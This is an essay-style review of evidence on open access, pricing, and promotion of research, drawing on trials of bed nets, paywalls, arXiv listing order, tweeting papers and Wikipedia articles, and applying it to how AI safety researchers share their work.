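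*The Impacts of Open Access on Scientists, Inventors, and the Public* (Staudt, 2020), a draft paper, fits Davis's account less neatly. Staudt started from 2.8 million biomedical articles and compared how citations changed after an article appeared on PubMed Central with citations to articles that never appeared there. Posting was followed by at most 7% more citations from scientists and at most 10% more from patents, but 16% to 45% more from Wikipedia. This suggests that Wikipedia's editors depend on free copies more than scientists or inventors do.

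Authors and publishers often choose which articles to post, so Staudt also estimated the effect on articles that were free only because the NIH required it. The gains were as high as 50% for scientists and 190% for patents, and the Wikipedia estimate was too imprecise to use. Most of the gain among scientists appeared to come from university researchers in fairly rich countries, although according to Davis's explanation they already had access. The 190% figure for patents is several times what Bryan and Ozcan's results imply, so I trust the lower estimates more.

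### What practitioners do with full access

Patents cover only inventors. To see how other practitioners use journals, Moorhead, Holzmeyer and colleagues gave 336 American physicians and 92 staff of public health charities access to Stanford University's roughly 9,000 health journals for up to a year and logged what they opened (*In an Age of Open Access to Research Policies*, 2015).

All the physicians and charity staff had volunteered, but only 34% of the physicians and 67% of the staff opened any articles. Physicians who did averaged 1.2 articles a week and charity staff 2.2, but a few heavy users raised these averages, and more than half opened fewer than 20 articles over the whole period. Physicians who made little use of the service gave reasons that included lacking time, having access elsewhere and forgetting about it.

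Paywalls mattered for the minority who read research. About 77% of the articles that physicians opened, and 61% of those that charity staff opened, were not otherwise free. The study also included a small randomised trial that limited half the physicians to free articles in their first month and the other half in their twelfth. The 29 physicians in the comparison averaged 9.8 clicks on articles in the month with full access and 4.7 in the restricted month. Clicks that led to a paywall still counted, so some physicians had probably stopped trying to open articles.

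Half of the articles the physicians opened were less than a year old, and the NIH rule at the time let publishers keep such articles closed. Papers from NIH-funded research accepted on or after July 1, 2025 must now be free immediately, according to UT Southwestern's *Major changes in NIH open access requirements* (2025).

### From a citation to a changed decision

Even if free access causes more policy citations, it may not change policy. An official who needs a source for a sentence in a report may find one paper behind a paywall and instead cite a free paper that makes the same point. The free paper gains a citation, but the report's recommendation stays the same. Similarly, a firm may cite a free paper in a patent for an invention it would have made anyway.

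Hardisty and Haaga (2008), in *Diffusion of treatment research*, came closer to measuring decisions. In two experiments, they gave mental health professionals either no reference to an article, an ordinary reference, a reference with a link, or a reference to a free copy, and asked them to find and read it. A week later, the participants read a case description on the same topic and recommended a treatment. Free access made participants more likely to read the article in both experiments, but more likely to recommend the treatment it supported in only one. The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers had pointed participants to a relevant article and asked them to read it. Officials rarely get such a request, and the evidence on their use of free papers comes mostly from policy citations.

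For AI safety, the patent studies are most relevant to small companies and nonprofits that want to read paywalled work on governance or law. Free access would probably add few policy citations. If access explained the whole gap between free and closed social science papers from 2011, making 100 closed papers free would lead policy documents to cite one more of them. Authors who pay publishers' usual fees would spend $100,000 to $500,000 on those 100 papers. Because governments are currently interested in AI, policy documents probably cite AI governance papers more often than social science papers in general, which would lower the cost per additional cited paper.

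Engineers can already open nearly all technical safety papers, much like the physicians in Moorhead and colleagues' study during their months of full access. Engineers, too, may leave a free paper unread because they lack time or have never heard of it. Of the 38 physicians the team interviewed, 29 had never heard of the NIH policy that was making tens of thousands of new health articles free every year.

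## Does charging a price reduce uptake, and do people value what is free?

Most of the physicians in Moorhead and colleagues' study made little use of their free journals, and lack of time may not be the only reason. Perhaps people don't value what they get for free, in which case a small price might make them take research more seriously. Economists have tested this idea mostly with health products in poor countries, where charities have long disagreed about whether to charge.

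Supporters of free distribution think that even a small price deters many people who would have used the product. Supporters of charging argue that a price may put off people who would never use the product (a selection effect) and may make buyers use it more because they don't want to waste the money they spent (a sunk-cost effect). Both sides can be partly right, because a price can deter many would-be users and still raise the share of buyers who use what they bought. The share of people who end up using a product is its uptake (the share who obtain it) multiplied by the share of those people who use it.

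### Bed nets in Kenya

Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, tested both sides' claims with insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect against malaria. They randomly assigned 20 clinics that offered prenatal care in western Kenya to different net prices or a control group. Five clinics gave the nets away, five charged $0.15, three charged $0.30, three charged $0.60, and four served as controls. Even $0.60 was a 90% discount, and slightly less than pregnant women in the region normally paid. Three to 10 weeks later, the team made unannounced home visits to 226 women who had received nets to see whether they were using them.

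| Price | Women who got a net | Use among owners, compared with free nets |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 99% | |
| $0.15 | 92% | 13 points lower |
| $0.30 | 82% | 2 points lower |
| $0.60 | 41% | 10 points higher |

These uptake figures are averages across clinics. When Cohen and Dupas analysed the women individually, they estimated that uptake fell by 60 percentage points when the price rose from zero to $0.60. They found no statistically significant differences in use, and so no evidence that women who got a free net were less likely to use it. Charging also did not direct nets to the women who needed them most. Women who paid were no more anaemic (a common sign of malaria in pregnancy) than the average woman at the control clinics.

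Cohen and Dupas call the share of all the women who were using one of the nets "effective coverage". It was 65% at the free clinics, which implies that about 66% of the women who got a free net were using it (0.99 × 0.66 = 0.65). At the clinics charging $0.60, they report effective coverage of only 15%, but their other figures imply about 31%, since 41% of women bought a net and about 76% of buyers used it. The gap probably comes from their sample for this calculation, which includes every woman who did not get a net but only those owners picked for a home visit. Owners are therefore underrepresented, especially where many women did not buy.

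Free distribution does much better on either figure. Because so few women bought a net at the highest price, the estimates of use are imprecise and don't rule out a large increase in use among buyers. But even if every buyer had used her net, coverage at $0.60 would have been 41%, still well below 65%. A price can increase the number of users only if the share of people who still buy exceeds the share of free recipients who would have used the product.

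The women who weren't using their nets most often said they were waiting for the baby to be born or for an old net to wear out. In a separate study by Dupas, about 90% of both buyers and free recipients were using their nets after a year. *Free bednets to fight malaria*, a case study by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials on poverty, describes a similar trial in the general population. Coverage in that trial was still considerably higher with free nets after a year.

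Charging for a net differs from charging for a paper in two ways. Cohen and Dupas suspect that the women were short of cash, which would explain why $0.60 deterred so many from buying something they valued. Few engineers at AI companies are short of cash. After years of advertising, Kenyans also knew what a net was for and what it cost in a shop, so they had no reason to take a low price as a sign of poor quality. Cohen and Dupas warn that their results don't apply to products new to the public. A report from an unfamiliar institute is closer to a new product, so its readers may be more inclined to judge it by its price.

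### Separating selection from the effect of having paid

If buyers use a product more than people who get it free, they may have been keener on it to begin with, or paying may have changed their behaviour. In *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010) devised a way to separate these explanations. Their team went door to door in Lusaka, Zambia, offering about 1,260 households a chlorine solution that makes water safe to drink, at a random price below the usual 25 cents. Households that agreed to buy then got a random discount, so people who had accepted the same offer paid different amounts. The team later tested the water in their homes for chlorine.

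The offer price determines who buys, so comparing buyers who accepted different offers but ended up paying the same amount measures selection. Comparing buyers who accepted the same offer but paid different amounts measures the sunk-cost effect.

There was a clear selection effect. According to J-PAL's summary, a 10% price increase reduced purchases by 6.7%, but use among those who still bought the chlorine rose by 4%. The number of users therefore fell by about 3% (0.933 × 1.04 = 0.97), so better selection made up for more than half of the lost buyers. Ashraf and colleagues found no consistent evidence of a sunk-cost effect. Cohen and Dupas had added a similar surprise discount at the Kenyan clinics that charged, and also found no significant effect of the amount paid on use.

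The Zambian trial compared low prices with each other and had no group offered the chlorine free from the start. Even so, the two trials together are strong evidence against the idea that paying makes people value a product more. Supporters of charging have better evidence for their claim that a price selects keener users, but this selection did not increase the total number of users in either trial.

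Mayors in a Brazilian experiment were willing to pay for research findings. This shows only that they expected the findings to be useful, not that paying would make them more likely to act on what they read. A think tank that charges for its reports because it believes officials respect what they pay for would need other evidence.

### Is zero a special price?

Psychologists have found that demand can jump when a price falls to zero. Suppose a shop sells a good chocolate and a plain one, then cuts both prices by a cent, which makes the plain one free. The price difference is unchanged, but more people choose the plain chocolate. Zhang, Lane and Grisolia, who later tested this zero-price effect in a field experiment, note that studies disagree about its direction. Their own results suggest that people decide whether to buy something mainly by what they gain, and whether to take something free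 mainly by what seems socially appropriate.

Fan, Cai and Bodenhausen (2022), in *The boomerang effect of zero pricing*, offer an explanation for the disagreement. They argue that a free offer pleases people but also makes them think harder about drawbacks other than price, such as travel and waiting. In their account, people are a little suspicious of a free offer, and their attention isn't taken up, as it would be with a low price, by whether the product is worth the money. They ran five studies, one using records from a tutoring company that teaches both online and in person, and report that a zero price attracted more people than a low price when the other drawbacks were small, and fewer when they were large.

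In the Kenyan study, the amount charged seems to have mattered more than whether there was a price at all. Raising the price of a net from nothing to $0.15 reduced uptake by seven percentage points, while raising it from $0.30 to $0.60 reduced uptake by 41. Getting a net took little extra effort, since the women were already at the clinic, so Fan and colleagues' account would predict a larger drop when the price rose from zero.

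### Two months without a paywall

Six leading education journals were free to read for most of January and February 2017. Their publisher was moving its website and removed the paywall so that subscribers wouldn't lose access. Articles normally cost non-subscribers $36. The publisher didn't announce the change, so readers could not plan for it, which makes this a good natural experiment. In *When Paywall Goes AWOL*, Gershenson, Polikoff and Wang (2019) compared monthly downloads before, during and after the two months and concluded that free access raised downloads by 60% to 80%.

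The estimates by Gershenson and colleagues imply a larger increase in downloads than they reported. They modelled the logarithm of downloads and read the coefficients (0.58 to 0.83) directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. Converted correctly (e^0.58 = 1.79 and e^0.83 = 2.29), the coefficients give increases of 79% to 129%. This is much closer to the 80% to 150% they got by comparing the extra downloads with the same months of the previous year. The paywall had therefore been cutting downloads by about half.

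The same association publishes *AERA Open*, which is always free. Its downloads fell by about a third, or 4,400 a month, while the other six journals were free. Some readers apparently read only a limited amount of education research and switched to journals they normally couldn't open. But most of the new downloads were not diverted from *AERA Open*, since two of the six journals alone together gained about 59,000 a month.

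The estimate that a paywall deters half of readers counts many who had a university subscription and never faced the $36 price, so the share deterred among people without a subscription must be higher. Gershenson and colleagues could not see who the new readers were or whether they used what they downloaded, so their study measures only uptake.

### The National Academies Press

The most detailed evidence on what readers will pay for research comes from the National Academies Press, which publishes American scientific academies' reports advising the government and has to cover its own costs. In 2001, leading scientists on the academy's board urged the press to give away its books as PDFs. They assured its director, Barbara Kline Pope, that people would still buy the printed books, according to Knowledge at Wharton (2007). Pope wasn't convinced and hired two marketing professors to test that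 claim.

The resulting paper, *Pricing Digital Content Product Lines* (Kannan, Pope and Jain, 2009), is based on an experiment on the press's website. Beisser explains in *Optimizing Your Web Presence*, an article for the trade magazine Book Business, that the site interrupted customers who were buying a printed book online and offered them a free or discounted PDF. These customers already had a book in their shopping cart, so their answers are more reliable than those of people asked to imagine a purchase.

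Michael Jensen, the press's director of web communications, told Book Business that 42% took the free PDF, while the others were willing to pay about $40 for the printed book, though Knowledge at Wharton puts the share at 46%. Either way, the scientists were wrong to think that free PDFs would do no harm to print sales. According to a 2011 post by IDEA, an organisation that promotes scientific literacy, the press adjusted the 42% to allow for books sold in other ways, such as through shops, and expected to lose a third of its print sales, worth about $1.9 million a year.

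The press decided to charge for most PDFs. For a $23 book, the model's recommended prices were $17.28 for the PDF and $27.28 for the PDF and printed book together. The press set its PDF prices at 75% of the print price, and its overall sales rose by 10%. It later made PDFs free in developing countries, where it sold few printed books anyway.

But the 42% and 46% figures cover only people who were already buying a printed book, and they were a tiny share of those who looked at the press's work. *The Short-Term Influence of Free Digital Versions of Books on Print Sales* reports that in 2006 about 11,500 people visited the free online version of one of the press's older books, a 1997 report on the US Army's tests with zinc cadmium sulfide. They read about four pages each, and few would have paid to do so. Four of them bought the printed book for $45 and two bought the PDF for $37.50, which earned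 the press $255.

In June 2011 the National Academies Press made all its PDFs free, more than 4,000 titles. About 65% of them were already free to everyone, according to infoDOCKET's *The National Academies Press Makes All PDF Books Free to Download* (2011). The press projected that downloads would rise from about 700,000 a year to more than 3 million by 2013. IDEA estimated that the press's annual book revenue would fall from about $5 million to $3 million. If both forecasts were right, the press lost about $0.87 in revenue for each extra download. It had prepared by cutting costs, for example by outsourcing printing and warehousing and dropping unprofitable books.

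Many people who now download the reports seem to be outside universities. The site asks how they will use the PDF, and 2.5 million had answered by 2022, according to Physics Today's *The death of expertise has been exaggerated* (2022). Diana Hicks of Georgia Tech and colleagues used machine learning to analyse the American answers, and found that the largest group came from personal internet addresses rather than academic or business ones. Some of these readers were probably professionals working at home. Still, people who take the trouble to explain why they want a report have usually found some value in it, although they paid nothing.

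The press was still selling paperbacks alongside the free PDFs in 2016, when researchers ran a randomised experiment on its site to find out how to sell more print copies. They describe the results in the American Marketing Association's *Winning the Freemium to Premium Product Wars* (2018) and warn that customers who have settled on a free version are hard to move to a paid one.

Pope cautioned that other academic publishers might not be able to copy the press's approach, because the academies' research projects pay for writing its books. AI safety institutes and think tanks are in a similar position. Grants or governments have usually paid for their reports before anyone reads them, so they lose little by giving the reports away.

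### Free books and cheaper books

Publishers have also tested whether free online copies reduce sales of academic books. Ronald Snijder ran an experiment with 400 books from Amsterdam University Press, some of which the press made free online. The free books got more online readers, but Snijder found no effect on sales. The Scholarly Kitchen (2013), a blog about academic publishing, objected that the experiment was very unlikely to detect one, because university libraries buy most academic books in the humanities, often through standing orders that don't depend on whether a free PDF exists. Many e-book buyers also want a file made for their reading device and may never see the PDF.

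This objection also explains why the Dutch result differs from the American one. The National Academies Press offered individual customers the free PDF as they were about to pay, and almost half took it. At Amsterdam University Press, whoever chose the books had little reason to look for a free copy. A later Dutch project paired 50 free books with 50 similar books that were sold as usual, and also found no clear effect on sales. A free edition is therefore less of a risk to sales for a publisher that sells mainly to libraries than for one that sells to individuals on its own website.

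Snijder studied the 400 books again five years later and found that the free ones were cited slightly more. This is consistent with the small effects economists have found for journal articles.

Price matters more when libraries can't afford the books. During the Second World War, the US government let American publishers reprint German science books without the German copyright owners' permission, and prices fell by about 25%. The economists Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser compared these books with similar Swiss ones, which were not eligible because Switzerland was neutral. They found that scientists cited the German books more after the reprints appeared, and that cheaper access particularly helped researchers at poorer institutions. A partial price cut was enough to increase use. However, the reprints also made books available that were hard to import in wartime.

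### When the main cost is time

For a busy professional, the price of a report is usually a small part of its cost. If an engineer's time is worth $100 an hour, a report that takes two hours to read costs $200 in time. A $36 fee raises the total to $236, so making the report free reduces the total cost by only 15%. A Kenyan woman already at the clinic spent very little time getting a net, so the price was most of its cost to her.

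However, readers look at a report for a minute before deciding whether to spend the two hours on it, and they often close it. The $36 is a lot to pay for that first minute, particularly when the report may be useless, which helps explain why a paywall can halve downloads. Many of the readers it turns away would have stopped after a page or two, like the visitors who read four pages of the Army report. Removing the paywall therefore increases downloads much more than it increases careful reading.

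The strongest argument for charging, that a price selects for people who will use the product, also fails for anything online. Selection is useful for bed nets because each net costs $5 to $7 and is wasted if nobody hangs it up. An extra download costs the author almost nothing, even if the file is never read. If a thousand people download a safety report and 900 never read it, a fee would have saved the author almost nothing and put off some of the 100 who did.

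Printed books and taught courses are different, because every copy or place costs money. Organisations that want more people to work on AI safety give both away. Suppose 100 people enrol in a free course and 40 finish it, and a small fee would reduce enrolment to 60, of whom 36 would finish. If the course consists of recorded lectures, it should be free, because more people finish. If each place takes up a teacher's time, the free course uses 2.5 places per person who finishes and the paid course uses 1.7. With a long waiting list, the paid course could fill the 40 places left empty by the fee, and if the new students finished at the same rate, 60 people would finish instead of 40.

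Even then, a fee isn't necessarily the best way to select students, because it favours people with money or an employer who will pay. In the Zambian trial, there was no sign that higher prices excluded poorer households, but the chlorine cost 25 cents at most, and a course fee could be hundreds of dollars. An application form or a short preliminary exercise selects for willingness to spend time, which students are most likely to run out of. A deposit that students get back when they finish might also help, because it gives them a financial reason to finish, whereas the evidence from Kenya and Zambia suggests that a non-refundable fee will not make them work harder.

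Fan and colleagues' results give another reason to be careful with free courses. In their studies, high non-monetary costs made free offers less attractive, and a course that takes several hours a week for two months has such a cost. Clearly stating the time commitment and explaining who pays for the course and why might reduce suspicion. But the studies' tutoring data come from after-school classes for children, and adults who apply for an AI safety course may be less wary of a free offer.

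An organiser can't judge from completion rates alone whether a fee works. Students who pay for online courses tend to finish more often than those who enrol for free, but they were probably more committed from the start. The number of free books a charity has mailed measures uptake but not how many people read them. The charity could contact a random sample of recipients a few months later and ask what they remember, much as Cohen and Dupas visited homes to look for nets.

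A course could copy the Zambian design more directly. The organisers would advertise a fee of, say, $50, then refund it to a random half of the students who paid. If the two halves finished at the same rate, the payment itself would have made no difference to completion. To measure selection, the organisers would also have to randomly vary the fee they advertised to each applicant, including no fee.

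## Once work is free, how much do venue and promotion matter?

The three main machine learning conferences have accepted more than 2,300 papers on AI safety since 2019, and nearly all of them are free. Reading them all at two hours each would take an engineer over two years of full-time work, so authors compete for attention through their choice of venue and how they promote their work. Researchers have run experiments on promotion, mostly in medicine and the natural sciences. There is little evidence about the choice between a forum, arXiv, a conference and a company blog beyond authors' accounts of their own experience.

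### A place at the top of the list

arXiv sends each field's readers a daily list of new papers, in roughly the order authors submitted them. In the early 2000s each day's list closed at 4 p.m. US Eastern time, so a paper submitted a minute later usually came near the top of the next one. Astrophysicists noticed this, and submissions spiked in the ten minutes after the deadline.

The first paper on arXiv's daily astrophysics list received a median of 83% more citations than papers lower down, although it held that position for only a day. Much of the gap is self-selection, because authors timed the submission of their best papers to get the top spot. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) therefore looked at papers that came first by accident, usually because nobody had submitted right after the deadline. These papers still had 44% more citations in astrophysics, and 38% and 71% more in two branches of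 particle physics. Readers also downloaded them 44% to 53% more often in the first few weeks.

The percentages are less precise than they look, because the medians are small whole numbers. The 71% figure compares a median of 12 citations with a median of seven, and a median of 11 instead of 12 would have made it 57%. Accidental first place was also not entirely random. It happened on days without an early rush, which may have been quiet days when every paper got more attention. This matters less in particle physics, where about two thirds of first places were accidental.

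Other lists show similar effects. In *Last but not Least*, Haque and Ginsparg (2010) found that particle physics papers near the end of the daily list gained almost as much as those near the top. The National Bureau of Economic Research emails economists a weekly list of new papers in effectively random order. In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues found that readers were about 30% more likely to view, download and later cite the paper listed first. They think that busy people skim the top and stop. However, their 2015 draft reported that papers lower on the list lost views and downloads but not citations, so the effect on citations is less certain than the effect on reading.

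Together these studies are good evidence that brief attention from the right readers can affect citations for years. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that a few extra early readers produce a few early citations, which lead other authors to the paper. They also suggest that authors could often cite any of several similar papers, and cite whichever they happen to know. If so, some of the citations a promoted paper gains would otherwise have gone to similar papers. A safety researcher who gets a paper to the top of a list that safety researchers already read may mostly be drawing readers away from a colleague's work.

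### Tweeting papers at random

Papers that people tweet about more also get more citations in almost every field anyone has checked. This could mean that good papers attract both. Several teams have therefore chosen papers at random, promoted some of them on Twitter (now X) and left the rest alone.

The most striking positive result came from the surgeon Jessica Luc and colleagues, who ran social media for heart and chest surgery journals. In June 2018, Luc tweeted 56 of 112 articles so that 11 colleagues, who had a combined 53,000 followers, could retweet them. The team reported that a year later the tweeted articles had gained an average of 3.1 citations, compared with 0.7 for the others.

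Philip Davis, who ran the trials of free access, doubted this. In *Intention to Tweet*, Davis (2020) reported finding only 23 of the 56 tweeted articles, and the team would not share its data. A commenter later pointed to a full list, but found that some articles had fewer retweets than the paper described. Davis then rebuilt the dataset from a list of articles in the team's earlier work. About 2.4 years after publication, the tweeted articles in the rebuilt dataset averaged 5.5 citations and the others 4.9, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *tweeting study yields no benefit* (2020). The difference was not statistically significant.

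Luc and two co-authors replied that the data were their intellectual property and that results at one year need not match those at 2.4 years, as Davis (2020) recounts in *Tweeting-Citations Authors Speak, Finally*. But citations accumulate, so for both sets of figures to be right, the untweeted articles must have collected 4.2 citations each outside the year of the trial, and the tweeted ones only 2.4. Chance or a difference between citation databases might explain some of that, but the original result is too doubtful to rely on.

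*Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) describes a more careful trial. Eleven life scientists, with an average of about 15,000 followers, each took one journal. Each month the coordinator picked five new papers from a journal at random. The scientist tweeted one in their usual style and left the other four as controls. They repeated this ten times per journal, for a total of 110 tweeted papers and 440 controls, and didn't tell their followers about the experiment.

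In the five journals with download data, the tweeted papers had 3.9 times as many downloads as the controls on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as many the next day, and then the difference faded. Three years later, the tweeted papers had 7% more citations in one database (8.6 against 8.0) and 12% more in another (13.4 against 12.0), but neither difference was statistically significant. Branch and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 330 to 770 tweeted papers to confirm effects of that size, so the trial rules out a large gain but could have missed a small one.

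The tweets brought so little traffic that we would expect only a small gain in citations. On average, people saw each tweet 2,973 times but clicked through to the paper only 18 times. In Haque and Ginsparg's data, astrophysics papers that landed in the top six places by accident had a median of 15 more early downloads and two more citations than papers well down the list. The tweets brought a similar number of clicks and 0.6 to 1.4 more citations. This comparison is rough because it sets medians against means and downloads against clicks, but it suggests that tweets do little for citations mainly because they send so few people to the paper.

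A trial in neurosurgery had even less traffic. In *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*, Vieli, Battilana and colleagues (2024) promoted 89 of 177 articles with one post each from their journal's account, which had fewer than 3,500 followers when they checked three years later. The posts didn't increase visits to the articles, so they brought no extra readers who might cite them. *Does social media promotion influence citation counts?* (Schmidt, Theiler and colleagues, 2025) reports that after 4.5 years the promoted articles had fewer citations than the others (12.8 against 16.5). The difference was not significant and is probably chance, since it's hard to see how a tweet could put people off citing a paper.

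Branch and colleagues also summarise three earlier trials. Tonia and colleagues promoted half of 130 public health papers on a journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter. Ladeiras-Lopes and colleagues tweeted half of 694 cardiology papers, but also made those papers free for 24 hours. Peres and colleagues promoted 24 headache papers with press releases, graphics, videos and news coverage, and compared them with 24 others.

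| Trial | Promotion | Difference in citations |
|---|---|---|
| Tonia and colleagues | Blog, Facebook and Twitter | +13% |
| Ladeiras-Lopes and colleagues | One tweet and a day's free access | +12% |
| Luc and colleagues, as rebuilt by Davis | One tweet, with retweets | +12% |
| Peres and colleagues | Full campaign | +11% to +19% |
| Branch and colleagues | One tweet by a well-followed scientist | +7% to +12% |
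| Schmidt and colleagues | One tweet by a journal | −23% |

Three of these teams reported a significant gain in citations, but the gain that Luc and colleagues found is not significant in Davis's version of the data. Peres and colleagues found a significant gain in only two of three databases. The gain that Ladeiras-Lopes and colleagues reported disappears under a method that allows for how unevenly citations are spread across papers. Five of the six differences are positive, but a split at least that favourable would occur about one time in nine if promotion had no effect, so this is only weak evidence that promotion helps. Both a gain of about 10% and no gain are plausible.

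### Why the trials disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies is noise, because a few highly cited papers can determine the average of a small group. The teams often underestimated this. Vieli and colleagues planned their sample on the assumption that citation counts would have a standard deviation of about 2.4, but after two years it was 7.4 in one group and 12.1 in the other. Short follow-up makes the problem worse. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* compared 80 tweeted articles with 82 others after about a year, when the median article in each group had a single citation.

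The treatments also differed. A tweet from a journal with few followers may reach almost nobody, whereas a press campaign can reach newspapers. The control articles sometimes got publicity too, since nobody can stop other people from tweeting about them. One commenter on Davis's reanalysis noticed that a journal's own account had tweeted one of them during the trial.

Who the readers are may matter most. Branch and colleagues note that accounts with more than 10,000 followers typically have as many followers among the public, who don't write papers, as among scientists. Everyone on arXiv's astrophysics list is looking for astrophysics to read. For someone who wants to reach engineers or officials, a large social media account may be more useful than such a list, because a click from a practitioner could matter more than a citation. None of these trials recorded who clicked.

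These trials all promoted papers chosen at random, or nearly so, whereas authors normally promote work they are proud of to people who follow them for that subject. Vieli and colleagues suspect that promoting a few very interesting papers works better than promoting everything, but their evidence is an earlier comparison in which editors chose the papers, and those papers may have been more popular even without promotion.

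Önder (2023) studied research that economists had chosen to summarise for a wider audience in columns on the site VoxEU. To separate the effect of tweets from the quality of the research, the study used differences in when the site published each column. It estimates that at least one tweet about a column raised citations to the underlying paper by 16% to 25%. The estimate is valid only if timing affects citations through Twitter alone. A column published on a busy reading day may also get more visitors on the site itself, and the estimate would then include citations that came from those visits rather than from Twitter.

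Safety researchers can reasonably expect a thread about a new paper to get more people to open it, with little effort on their part. An ordinary thread might add perhaps one citation. A thread that sends several hundred machine learning researchers to the paper might do much better, but no one has tested this in a trial.

### Writing for Wikipedia

An encyclopedia article keeps attracting readers for years, long after a tweet is forgotten. In *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) tested whether such articles influence scientists. They paid doctoral students $100 an article to write 43 Wikipedia articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that the site didn't cover. In January 2015 they uploaded a random half and held back the rest. The uploaded articles, or the longer pages that Wikipedia's editors merged them into, averaged more than 4,400 views a month.

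Few scientists admit to using Wikipedia, so instead of counting citations, Thompson and Hanley measured how closely the wording of new chemistry papers resembled each of the 43 articles before and after the upload. Similarity to the uploaded articles rose relative to the held-back ones, by about 2% of the average similarity. An earlier draft put this at roughly one word in 830. The effect was clearest in introductions and weakest in methods sections, which suggests that chemists used the articles more to describe their field than to design experiments. But Thompson and Hanley only looked at papers from the three to nine months after the upload, and most of the experiments in those papers were probably planned before it.

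Thompson and Hanley estimate that each article slightly influenced about 250 papers. This is a rough guess, because they assumed that the whole effect fell on the 4% of papers most similar to the article, and then scaled up from one publisher's journals to the entire market.

They also compared the research papers cited in the two sets of articles. Those cited in the uploaded articles received 91% more citations than those in the held-back ones. This is a far larger increase than any from tweeting, but the estimate is based on only 107 references in 43 articles, and a simpler statistical model found no significant difference. A second round with 45 econometrics articles drew less than a thirtieth of the views and was too small to show anything.

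A 1978 strike at the *New York Times* provides similar evidence. The newspaper stopped printing for a time, but its journalists kept choosing medical papers to write about. Papers it covered in normal times got about 73% more citations in their first year. Those chosen during the strike, when nobody could read the stories, got no such boost. Being chosen was therefore not enough to raise citations, so the publicity itself must have mattered.

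For AI safety, Wikipedia seems best suited to established ideas. The trial's chemistry topics came from textbooks and course syllabuses, and Wikipedia's editors are unlikely to accept an article about one new preprint. A clear article on a settled topic, with references to the main papers, could reach students and engineers who never look at arXiv. But the trial is more than ten years old, and many people who would have opened Wikipedia in 2015 now ask a chatbot, which may draw on the same article without sending them to it.

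### Posting before peer review

Machine learning researchers must also decide whether to post a paper before a conference has reviewed it. Posting early may bring more citations, and it might affect the conference's decision. Reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a submission, but they can often find out if it's already on arXiv, which could help famous authors.

Elazar and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance*, used submissions to the ICLR conference from 2018 to 2022 to study whether posting a paper on arXiv early affects its acceptance. They adjusted for each paper's topic and authors, but couldn't observe its quality directly, so they used later citations to correct for it. They attributed any extra citations of early-posted papers to higher quality and subtracted a matching amount from those papers' advantage in acceptance.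 The remaining effect was at most small, and it didn't differ significantly between well-known and little-known authors or between high- and low-ranked institutions.

The correction assumes that early posting doesn't raise citations. If it does, as the evidence from astrophysics suggests, the correction subtracts too much and understates how much early posting helps a paper get accepted. Either way, there is no sign that posting early hurts a paper's chances, and people can read the paper months sooner.

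Those readers come quickly. In Haque and Ginsparg's data, nearly every astrophysics paper had at least ten downloads on its first day, but after ten days fewer than 1% had that many in a day. An author who plans to write a summary or thread should have it ready when the paper goes up.

### Should forum posts go on arXiv?

Much alignment research appears first as posts on the Alignment Forum or LessWrong, and researchers there have argued for years about whether to turn more of it into papers. They argue from personal experience. Nobody has tested the question by converting randomly chosen posts into papers and counting the readers.

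Supporters of arXiv say that it brings readers from outside the alignment community, some of whom will build on the work or find mistakes in it. Their citations should then attract more readers and more citations, much as Haque and Ginsparg suggest for papers at the top of a list. The usual success story is a post that classified the ways a measure stops being useful once people aim at it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A colleague pushed to turn the post into a paper, which took about another hundred hours of writing, diagrams and editing. The paper got seven citations in its first year and about 50 more over the next few. The post might have received some of these anyway, but academics seldom cite forum posts, so the paper probably made a large difference.

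The time needed to turn a post into a paper varies widely. One supporter thought that a post already written like a paper could be ready in under an hour. Another author, who had spent perhaps 20 hours writing a post about why people work on the theory of agents, logged 89 hours turning it into a paper, and a co-author spent another 20 to 60. Some of that time improved the work by adding new material, figures and references, while the rest went on adopting a scholarly tone and adjusting page margins.

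arXiv may also refuse the result. Its moderators rejected a well-regarded post on how small neural networks learn arithmetic, on the grounds that it was a blog post. The author had a properly typeset version made, and they rejected that too. They also turned down a book-length series on the safety of brain-like AI, which its author then put on another free repository. A few rejections don't reveal how often this happens, since people are more likely to report a surprising refusal than a routine acceptance.

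In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers (papers that argue for a view) unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Workshop acceptance generally isn't enough. This affects a good deal of conceptual and governance writing on AI safety. Forum users used to recommend arXiv's "computers and society" category for such pieces, but it belongs to the computer science section, so the rule applies there too. The section still accepts ordinary research papers before peer review.

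### The case for staying on the forums

A forum post can go online the day it is finished, and its first commenters may be among the few people who already understand the problem. Participants spent perhaps 50 hours in total discussing the Goodhart post, more time than reviewers spend on most papers. One alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience had published no peer-reviewed papers on the subject in two years of full-time work, yet believed that far more neuroscientists knew the ideas than would have if the time had gone into journal articles. This researcher reads other people's papers closely and contacts them, and some have replied that no one else outside their circle seemed to have read the paper in detail.

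The same researcher's main objection to conferences was that writing for reviewers could halve some people's progress or push them towards problems that conferences like. Critics answered that few researchers contact strangers so energetically, and that newcomers without a doctorate need publications to be taken seriously. They also warned that work that looks like progress on a forum can repeat older work, which a reviewer would quickly recognise.

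Both sides could be right about different people. Authors do the work of turning a post into a paper, but much of the benefit goes to readers they will never meet, so they probably convert too few posts. That is a reason for a funder to pay for typesetting and editing. One author paid about $200 to have a post typeset, which is very little compared with 89 hours of a researcher's time. The case for requiring papers from everyone is weaker, because most posts contain too little for a paper, and their authors would do better to move on to the next problem.

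### Company blogs

AI companies can publish on their own sites, where they control the timing and don't need a reviewer's approval. After Anthropic and then OpenAI started blogs for their alignment research, a LessWrong user suggested that Google DeepMind start one for its informal findings. A DeepMind researcher replied that the team already posted such work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and that a separate site would mainly help the company's reputation. A separate site might bring a piece more readers, but weak research would benefit as much as strong research.

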